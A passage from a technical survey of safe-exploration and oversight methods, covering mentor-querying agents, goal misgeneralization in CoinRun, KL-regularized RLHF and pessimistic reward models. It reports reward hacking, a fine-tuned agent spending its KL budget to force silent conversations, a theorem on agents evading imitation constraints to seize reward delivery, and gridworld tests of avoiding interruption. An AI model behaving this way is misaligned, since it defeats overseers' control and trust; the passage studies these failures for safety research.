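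The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and then tries to follow that hypothesis's best policy. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still holds predicts that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. After each step, it updates the hypotheses' weights using the new state and whatever the advisor did, and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a cutoff, η.

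In the two-lever example, one delegation is enough to identify the true world. The agent draws one of the two worlds and would pull the lever that is safe there, but under the other hypothesis the advisor would never pull that lever, so the agent delegates. The advisor pulls the lever that is safe in the true world, and the probability of the wrong hypothesis drops to zero.

As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, an action passes the check only if the real advisor might take it, so the agent can't enter a trap. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about which actions are safe, not about which safe action is best. The chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). Cohen and Hutter's safety bound has almost the same form, in which the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, or (1 − β)N if the relevant world-model is one of N equally likely ones.

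As with BoMAI, the number of delegations is limited by how much the agent has to learn. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so it expects to learn something each time, and with N hypotheses it has at most ln N nats of information to learn. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to ln N / (ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound from Kosoy's proof is about 61,000 delegations. Many problems would need far fewer, since a single delegation can rule out several hypotheses.

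Regret here is the shortfall against the best policy, not against the advisor, on a scale from 0 to 1. With suitable settings, it is at most

C × [ N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

where C is an unspecified constant and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. A horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound to a tenth, while the permitted number of delegations grows only tenfold. But N⁶ is a heavy price. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound is below 1 for ten hypotheses only if the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is over 30 million steps. For 1,000 hypotheses, it has to be about 10²⁰ steps.

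The check also depends on probabilities of exactly zero. A neural network trained to predict the advisor would normally give every action at least a tiny probability. If Kosoy's algorithm used those predictions directly, the check would never trigger a delegation. The theorem excludes such models, because an advisor who might do anything isn't ε-sane in a world with traps. A designer who wanted to use a neural network would have to add a threshold and prove that it works.

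### Advice that carries over to similar states

Kosoy's agent can return to the same state many times, but the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) may never see the same input twice. An input is a point in n-dimensional space, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent never observes this probability; it learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks.

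The aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of getting through the whole run safely. Plaut and colleagues want both the *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor, and the share of steps with a query to go to zero as the run gets longer. It isn't enough for the average extra risk per step to go to zero, because small risks can add up to a large one over many steps, as in the exploding bandit.

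The bounds rely on an assumption called *local generalization*, which makes advice useful on new inputs. If the agent is at x and does what the mentor would do at x′, instead of what the mentor would do at x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.01, this adds at most one percentage point of risk.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million random inputs and 1,000 queries. The agent never queries in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. With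 L = 1, each mistake adds an average of 1/40,000 to the risk, so the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

The mentor's policy in this example is too irregular to learn, so the positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "act if x is above some cutoff" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can act on the smaller of two inputs but not on the larger.

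Even this simple class is hard to learn if an adversary chooses each input, since the adversary can keep picking points close to where the cutoff might be. So when only the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires *smooth* inputs, which means that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. The inputs don't have to be smooth if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force.

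### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) extends the result to reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no restarts. It redefines regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting state, minus what the agent earned.

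Local generalization now applies to what happens next: copying the mentor's action from a nearby state can only slightly change the probabilities of the next state. With two actions, the algorithm works as follows. It first replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weights. Then, at each step, it does the following:

1. It proposes an action by a weighted random vote among the policies.
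2. It looks up earlier states where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor chose this same action. If none of them is within a distance r, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. With probability k/T, where T is the length of the run, it learns from the mentor's answer, asking for one if it hasn't already. It multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor by 0.37 and rescales the weights.

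Step 4 limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and step 2 limits the loss from each mistake. The paper sets r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both the regret and the number of queries then grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so their averages per step go to zero.

For example, suppose the states lie between 0 and 1, and L, σ, the VC dimension and the constants hidden in the bounds all equal 1. Over a million steps, the agent makes about 32,000 learning queries and up to 360 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so the total extra risk could be as high as 36%. Over 10¹² steps, the agent could make about 22,000 mistakes, but each would add at most a millionth, so the total would be at most about 2%. The maximum extra risk is lower for the longer run because the agent has a stricter standard for what counts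 as familiar.

The same algorithm avoids catastrophe and earns reward without modification. Its safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can treat drifting away from the states the mentor would visit as the catastrophe. Drifting away reduces reward by at most one unit per step, so the total lost reward is at most about T times the safety bound.

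### What the bound excludes

The biggest limitation is dimension. The expected number of learning queries is exactly k, so their share of all steps is easy to work out:

| Dimensions of the state | Share of a million steps with a learning query | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Queries about unfamiliar states are in addition to these. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent existing data would help, since it currently has to cover the whole space with queries.

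The list of policies can also be enormous. A standard bound on its size for a class with VC dimension d is (41T)^d. With d = 5 and T = one million steps, the bound is about 10³⁸, so the agent can have much the same computational problem as a Bayesian agent with too many hypotheses. The mentor-querying agent also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It doesn't need to know L or the space in which local generalization holds, as long as the distances come from such a space.

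The bound also doesn't guarantee absolute safety, since the agent may cause disasters if the mentor does. Much less is possible without a mentor. Sarah Liaw and Plaut proved in *Learning When Not to Learn* that, if every input is far from anything familiar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Acting might always be good or always disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. The regret bound for their abstaining agent also grows exponentially with the dimension.

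### How the assumptions differ

| | Pessimistic agent | Kosoy's agent | Plaut and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A countable class containing the true world, and another containing the mentor's policy | N pairs of world and advisor, one of them true; the reward for each state | A learnable class containing the mentor's policy; distances between states |
| What may repeat | Nothing has to | The same states | Similar states |
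| What the mentor must do | Follow some policy in the class | Avoid every trap, and sometimes take the best action | Follow a fixed policy that depends only on the current state |
| Reward guarantee | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Close to the best possible, with a bound | Close to the mentor's, with a bound |

Plaut and colleagues' agent gives up the most. It has no model of the world and learns nothing from rewards, so it can't find a better plan than its mentor's. In return, it can handle a world whose dynamics no one has described, while Kosoy's agent can handle only the worlds on its list.

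Kosoy's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent require more of the mentor than the pessimistic agent does. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's choices depend on the whole history, while the other two require them to depend only on the current state. This rules out a human supervisor who gets tired or remembers what happened yesterday, unless the state includes this information. Kosoy's advisor must also be safe in every state, including those she would never have entered herself.

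### Parenting in five gridworlds

Experiments on asking for help have mostly used simpler rules than these algorithms. In *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent decides whether a situation is familiar by looking at the four cells around it. If it has asked for guidance f times in identical surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, then asks with probability 0.5 after one request and 0.25 after two. When it asks, it proposes two actions, and the "parent" picks one or rejects both. The agent also records clips of its behaviour and later asks the parent to compare them. It trains its policy directly on the parent's answers, without inferring a reward function.

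Frye and Feige used five gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017 to represent different safety problems. In the one about unsafe exploration, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into water. The team trained each kind of agent from scratch 1,000 times and counted deaths before it learned the best policy:

| Agent | Deaths in training | Requests for guidance | Comparisons of clips |
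|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Clips only | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

The clips-only agent and the most cautious agent needed about the same number of answers, but the first died 47 times and the second less than once on average, a difference due almost entirely to asking before acting.

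Two of the other gridworlds tested whether the agent would avoid interruption or misbehave when unsupervised. After 50 queries, it never disabled the interruption in 100 trials. In another 100 trials, it never took a forbidden shortcut after the supervisor left, though in four of them the change in its surroundings made it walk into a wall. In a gridworld where the agent could irreversibly push a box into a corner, earlier parenting in similar layouts meant it needed fewer queries in new ones.

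In the last gridworld, the agent waters plants and can cheat by stepping into a bucket that makes the whole garden look watered. Frye and Feige also used this gridworld to test whether the agent could outperform its parent. The agent learned from clips of one step, then two, three and four, so that the parent could see the benefit of moves it wouldn't have chosen. The parent's own policy watered about two plants in ten steps. The agent's final performance was close to that of an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five in a version without the bucket.

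The parent in all these tests was a program that knew the true rewards and never made a mistake. Four neighbouring cells are also enough to spot water, but a danger that depended on something further away, or on the agent's earlier actions, could look familiar.

### CoinRun: asking too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested neural-network agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor.

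The team tried five rules that ask for help when the agent seems unsure which action to take, for example when its most probable action has a low probability. Over 1,000 levels, all five did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and it seldom asked when the coin appeared in an unusual place.

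Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those seen in training. It did better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five uncertainty rules. The team suspects this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to help.

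The other methods left a lot of room for improvement. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers in the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do, to choose at each step between the agent and the mentor. Both did much better than any other method, and better than the mentor alone. The controller that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never otherwise. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near ledges. The team concluded that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin at all.

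This is a serious problem for any rule based on familiarity. If the agent measures distance with features that leave out the coin, a level with the coin in the wrong place looks like one it already knows. Local generalization fails in that feature space, since two states that look identical can require different actions. The trained network apparently kept only one of the hypotheses "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall". A Bayesian agent that considered both would have found that they fit the training data equally well, and a pessimistic one would have had reason to ask for help as soon as the two goals required different actions.

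### Newer benchmarks

Several of the same researchers tested whether the CoinRun results hold more widely. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench and compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including CoinRun, other video games, small mazes and simulated robot arms. The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. Each step under expert control carries a penalty, and the score combines results at six penalty levels, from about a sixth of the average reward per step to the full amount.

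The designer in this benchmark has no access to the expert or the test levels when choosing a rule, so the team simulated both. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training levels and used the normal agent as the expert. This worked fairly well, because replacing the simulation with the real test conditions improved the choice of rule only slightly in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception.

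No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's uncertainty significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 environments, so the detector's advantage in CoinRun was not general. In 15 of 19 cases, controllers trained in the test environments did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal representations, which suggests that the missing coin is an example of a common problem.

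*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) examines similar questions for agents built on language models. Each task has gaps in its instructions, and the agent has to ask a specific question to fill each one, so random requests would do badly. The score combines the share of questions that are relevant with the share of gaps resolved. An agent that asks five questions, three of them relevant, and resolves three of four gaps scores 0.67. Another language model plays the human and checks each question against a prepared list.

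Logs of an agent's past behaviour don't record what would have happened if it had asked for help instead of acting. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every permitted option at 1,036 decision points in a simulated tool-use environment, which gave 3,115 outcomes. The options included acting, gathering more information and handing over to a human. They scored each option, taking irreversible errors into account. A controller trained to rank the options did slightly better than one trained only to predict their scores, with average utility 0.03 higher.

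*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) is closer to the theory. Its agent continually estimates its probability of success and passes the task to a stronger model when that has higher expected utility. The paper proves a regret bound that depends on how well calibrated these estimates are, and a simulation confirms that the method fails when calibration is poor. It is still an open question whether the uncertainty signals of real language models are accurate enough for this method.

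## Language models in place of the Bayesian mixture

A large language model partly fills the role of a Bayesian mixture over human policies, although it has no explicit list of hypotheses. After training on text by many people, it predicts what a person would write next. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats several ways of adapting language models as Bayesian inference, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters approximates the ideal Bayesian predictor.

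In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study a reward-maximising agent that has to stay close to a predictor of this kind. They prove that even an ideal Bayesian predictor may restrain the agent only weakly.

### Staying close to a base policy

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having it maximise the score from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. If the language model maximises this score too hard, it finds answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which is called *reward hacking*. The usual countermeasure is KL regularization, a penalty for departing from a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

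reward(y) − c × log( π(y) / base(y) )

Here π(y) and base(y) are the probabilities that the agent and the base policy give answer y, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* of the agent from the base policy. If the base policy gives some answer once in 1,000 attempts and the agent always gives it, the divergence is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. If the base policy never gives the answer, the divergence is infinite.

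That last property makes KL divergence a better safeguard than total variation distance, the alternative Cohen and colleagues compare it with. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so an agent with a limit of 1% on it could take a disastrous action 1% of the time, even if the base policy never takes it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, which is the behaviour the limit is supposed to prevent.

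The weak point of KL regularization is that the base policy is only an imitation of the people the designers trust. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it with probability 1%. This is a good imitator by the usual measure, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. But an agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from the person is infinite.

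### The weak-constraint theorem

The theorem concerns an imitator that predicts with the universal mixture, ξ, after watching trusted people act for some time. Suppose that an event E has just happened for the first time. For any value v below the best that the agent could achieve, there is a policy worth more than v whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits

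K is again the length of the shortest program, U is the agent's utility function and h is the history. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The proof constructs the policy and bounds its cost as follows:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts the actions of a policy worth more than v.
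2. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum above. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every program in the mixture, so when E happens, the variants have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of the reward-seeking policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself gives it. Following that policy costs at most Δ bits.

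This penalty applies once, however long the agent acts. If Δ is 1,000 bits and the agent acts for a million steps, the average is 0.001 bits per step. The variants resemble the deceptive hypotheses from the forum discussion of the pessimistic imitator. Such hypotheses have little effect when people sample from a Bayesian imitator, because their weight is small, but a reward maximiser has a reason to seek them out.

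Of the program lengths in the bound, K(U) is very small if the utility function just adds up rewards. The term K(v × ξ(h)) is harder to interpret. The search for a good policy needs a stopping threshold, which is the target value v multiplied by ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gave to the history. Since v can be any value below the optimum, one can choose it so that the threshold has a short description. Getting within about 1% of a desired value takes roughly seven bits, plus the bits that specify the threshold's order of magnitude. For a history with a million bits of surprise, the order of magnitude takes about 20 bits and some overhead.

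K(E) is small if the event E is simple. Extra training data helps only because some simple events happen during training, and there are always more to come. At step 837,412, for example, "step 1,000,000" is a simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient agent can imitate the base policy, which uses none of its KL budget, until such an event happens, and then switch to a different policy.

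The theorem holds no matter how safe the demonstrators were, but it doesn't prove that the resulting policy is harmful. That conclusion also requires assuming that near-maximal reward is itself a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that delivers it. The theorem would be less worrying if a safe policy could earn almost as much.

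### A teacher that says nothing

To look for a similar effect in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent built on the version of Mixtral-8x7B without any reinforcement learning. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

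Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token. But once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the divergence over the whole conversation. The agent could choose how much of the remaining allowance to use on each token. They did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

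With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. It used most of the nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying silent used almost no more. With 10 nats, the agent had too few to force silence every time, but it used almost all of them trying, with moderate success.

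An agent that always does something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggested.

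They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total divergence budget the same, the divergence per token halved, but the agent didn't behave more like Mixtral. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent as before, and with 20 they were more frequent. They recommend that developers track the total divergence, not just the average per token.

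The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using its budget to switch an imitator into a simple behaviour that the demonstrators would rarely show. But the theorem predicts behaviour that is simple *because* it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple anyway and happens to get a high reward from this classifier. Also, no new event in the conversations triggered the switch. Cohen and colleagues say that Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

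### Regularizing to the pessimistic imitator

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues replace the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible demonstrator-model gives it. As long as the true demonstrator's model is in the plausible set, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's own. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a budget that limits the former also limits the latter. In particular, the agent can't press the button if the demonstrator never would. As before, a small enough α makes these guarantees very likely to hold for the agent's whole life.

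They sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A Bayesian imitator rules out only actions it is sure the demonstrator would never take, while the pessimistic imitator also rules out actions the demonstrator might never take.

A drawback is that even good behaviour uses up the budget. In the earlier example, two plausible models disagree and the pessimistic imitator gives True and False a probability of 1/3 each. If the demonstrator answers True two-thirds of the time, an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly has a divergence from the imitator of 0.46 nats per answer, and any policy that always answers has a divergence of at least 0.41. The agent therefore has to be able to decline to act, and ideally it would then ask a human.

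In text generation, even rare disagreement would lead to many queries. If the plausible models left a 1% chance of a query at each token, the pessimistic imitator would finish a 256-token answer without help only 8% of the time. Cohen and colleagues cite the earlier theorem that the imitator's probability of asking goes to zero, but it applies to the imitator acting alone. They don't prove a similar result for a reward maximiser regularised to the imitator.

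Cohen and colleagues also did not test the remedy. Their fine-tuning experiment used only ordinary Mixtral as the base policy, because no one knew how to compute a pessimistic imitator of human text, even approximately. An ensemble of language models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of hypothesis. The version of their paper published in 2025 still describes the remedy as a theoretical alternative.

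In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that this kind of safety plan fails once people want an AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. For example, someone could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took intermediate steps that no person would have taken. Another commenter replied that where past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behaviour probably is too. The paper concedes part of the objection. It aims for "decently superhuman" performance that isn't catastrophic, and says any regularization of this kind could limit what the agent achieves.

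### Caution in best-of-N sampling

Other researchers have tested more modest forms of pessimism on language models, mostly by lowering the estimated reward of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this idea to *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the answers is good, but also that a bad one gets a mistakenly high score.

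Their method, *caution*, measures how unfamiliar an answer looks to the reward model. A second, smaller network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, which the language model itself wrote to a set of training questions. On a new answer, the squared error of this prediction is the measure of unfamiliarity, and the program chooses the answer with the highest value of

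estimated reward − λ × unfamiliarity

The idea reverses a method for exploration, in which an agent gets extra reward for reaching states that such a network predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and on the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

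| How the program picks an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy at large N. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but its table shows a drop from 82.6% to 81.1%. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which means that much of the benefit of caution there came from relying less on a bad reward model.

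Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of features. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. A predictor with lower error wasn't necessarily better, because it could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers. The larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones but gave slightly lower accuracy.

Some of the improvement probably came from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues say that many answers had the right number in the wrong form. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer lacked the required ending. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. They compared caution with three other sampling methods, but not with a program that only discards badly formatted answers. That comparison would have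 shown how much of the improvement was due to reasoning.

The paper also includes a theorem for a simple model in which answers are normally distributed random vectors. The true reward depends on only some directions in the space of answers, and the learned reward adds a spurious term from the other directions. If the spurious term varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N gets 29% less true reward than the best of the N answers has, at every N. With caution, the percentage lost goes to zero as N grows.

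In this model, the true reward from ordinary best-of-N keeps rising with N instead of falling, so the model doesn't reproduce the main problem in the experiments. It also assumes that the predictor's training data have no variation in the spurious directions. In the experiments, the training answers came from the same language model as the candidates, so they presumably had some of the same flaws.

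Caution differs from a worst case over hypotheses because it uses only one reward function. If an unusual but correct proof scored well under every reward function that fits the data, a worst case would leave its score high, but caution would lower it. Caution would also not detect sharp disagreement between plausible reward functions about an answer that looks familiar. Nothing equivalent to α or β bounds the chance of overestimating an answer, and the program must always return one of the N answers and cannot ask for help.

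### Pessimistic reward models and consensus sampling

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, come closer to a worst case over hypotheses. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

(average score of best-of-64 answers − average score of reference answers) + c × (error on the preference data)

The first part trains the reward model to give the best-of-64 answers as little advantage as possible, and the second keeps it consistent with people's stated preferences. In effect, the program searches for the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The error term acts as a gradual version of the plausible set's cutoff. But gradient descent returns a single network, and other unfavourable reward functions may fit the data equally well.

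The team trained small language models, with about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger model judged how often each summary was better than a human's:

| Reward model | Win rate (and KL divergence) with a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one narrowly gave the best result in the table. A divergence of 114 did no visible harm to these summaries, whereas 10 nats was enough to spoil Mixtral's conversations. The safe amount of divergence therefore depends heavily on how easy the reward is to exploit. Xu and colleagues also prove a performance bound, which assumes that the true reward function is in the model class and that the data cover the policy being compared.

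*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on steep gradients during training, which does not rely on pessimism. The paper still describes the KL penalty as standard.

Consensus sampling, the shortcut for applying the pessimistic imitator's rule to a fixed list of k models, also has a more general form, in which the designers assume that at least s of the models are safe without knowing which. To decide whether to accept a candidate output, the program uses the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, instead of only the lowest. It abstains if R attempts all fail. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proves that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

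The paper tests this with three sources of images, one of which hides a made-up credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts with s = 2, the program never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when it had one attempt and on none when it had four. The test was easy, because the tampered source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture a probability of 0, so its probabilities were bound to differ from those of the ordinary sources.

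Text is likely to be harder, because even harmless language models may overlap so little on long answers that the program would almost always abstain. The overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. According to the paper, overlap is likely to be greater on yes-or-no decisions and on tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

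## Which guarantees survive a finite approximation

A theorem about the ideal agent may or may not apply to the smaller agents in the experiments, depending on what its proof uses. Two of the pessimistic agent's guarantees, mentor-level performance and vanishing queries, require much less of the model class than the third, respect for precedent.

### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter derive mentor-level performance and vanishing queries from a single theorem. It applies to any pair of a world-model and a mentor-model that keeps some posterior weight forever. In the limit, the agent's own policy has at least as much value in the true world as the mentor-model has in the world-model. With probability 1, the true world and the mentor's true policy form such a pair, so the agent at least matches its mentor in the limit.

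The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, infinitely often, the pair predicts more reward than the agent's policy really earns, by some fixed margin.

1. The agent keeps drawing this pair with a probability that never falls below some positive number, and the noise Z is sometimes small enough for a query. So the agent keeps asking.
2. By watching the mentor, the agent learns what follows from the mentor's next k actions. Eventually all its plausible world-models predict this correctly.
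3. The agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value. If the mentor's next k actions were clearly better than its own, it would already be copying them. The extra reward must therefore come more than k steps later.
4. This holds for every k. But rewards more than k steps away are worth at most γᵏ, which shrinks to zero, so the margin can't persist.

The queries die out because Z is always positive and, in the limit, every pair the agent is still likely to draw predicts no more reward than the agent can count on without the mentor.

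This argument doesn't require a large class. With infinitely many models, Cohen and Hutter need an extra lemma to show that posterior weight can't keep shifting to ever less likely models, which is impossible in a finite class. A program with 1,000 world-models and 1,000 mentor-models therefore keeps both guarantees, provided the true world-model and the true mentor-model are among them.

But the rest of the agent has to be exact. The proof relies on draws from the exact posterior and a planner that finds the policy with the best worst case. It also requires Z to exceed 1 with positive probability, so that the agent never stops testing its own policy. If Z were always below 0.5, the agent could end up asking the mentor at every step, and the proof wouldn't apply.

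### The proof of respect for precedent

The proof uses μ′, a world identical to the true world μ except that reward stops permanently once some new event E happens. Let w be the prior weight of μ and c the weight of μ′ relative to μ.

Until E happens, μ and μ′ give every observation the same probability, so the weight of μ′ stays c times the weight of μ whatever the agent observes.

The next step limits how far the weight of μ can fall. Let wₜ be its current weight, μ(x) the probability that μ gives to the next observation and reward x, and m(x) the agent's average prediction over all its models. By Bayes' rule, the new weight after x is wₜ × μ(x) / m(x). Since x really occurs with probability μ(x), the average of the new inverse weight is

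Σ μ(x) × m(x) / (wₜ × μ(x)) = (1/wₜ) × Σ m(x) ≤ 1/wₜ

The sum covers the results that are possible in the true world, so the m(x) add up to at most 1. The inverse weight therefore never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale* (or a *martingale* if its average stays exactly the same). As in the imitator's safety proof, it has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, so the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to (1 − β)/c is at most (1 − β)/(cw). This bound holds whatever policy the agent follows, so it does not depend on the planner.

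If the weight of μ stays above that level, the weight of μ′ stays above 1 − β. The plausible set must then contain μ′, because a set without it would have less than β of the posterior. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either chooses a policy with a positive one or asks its mentor because Y = 0. It therefore never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

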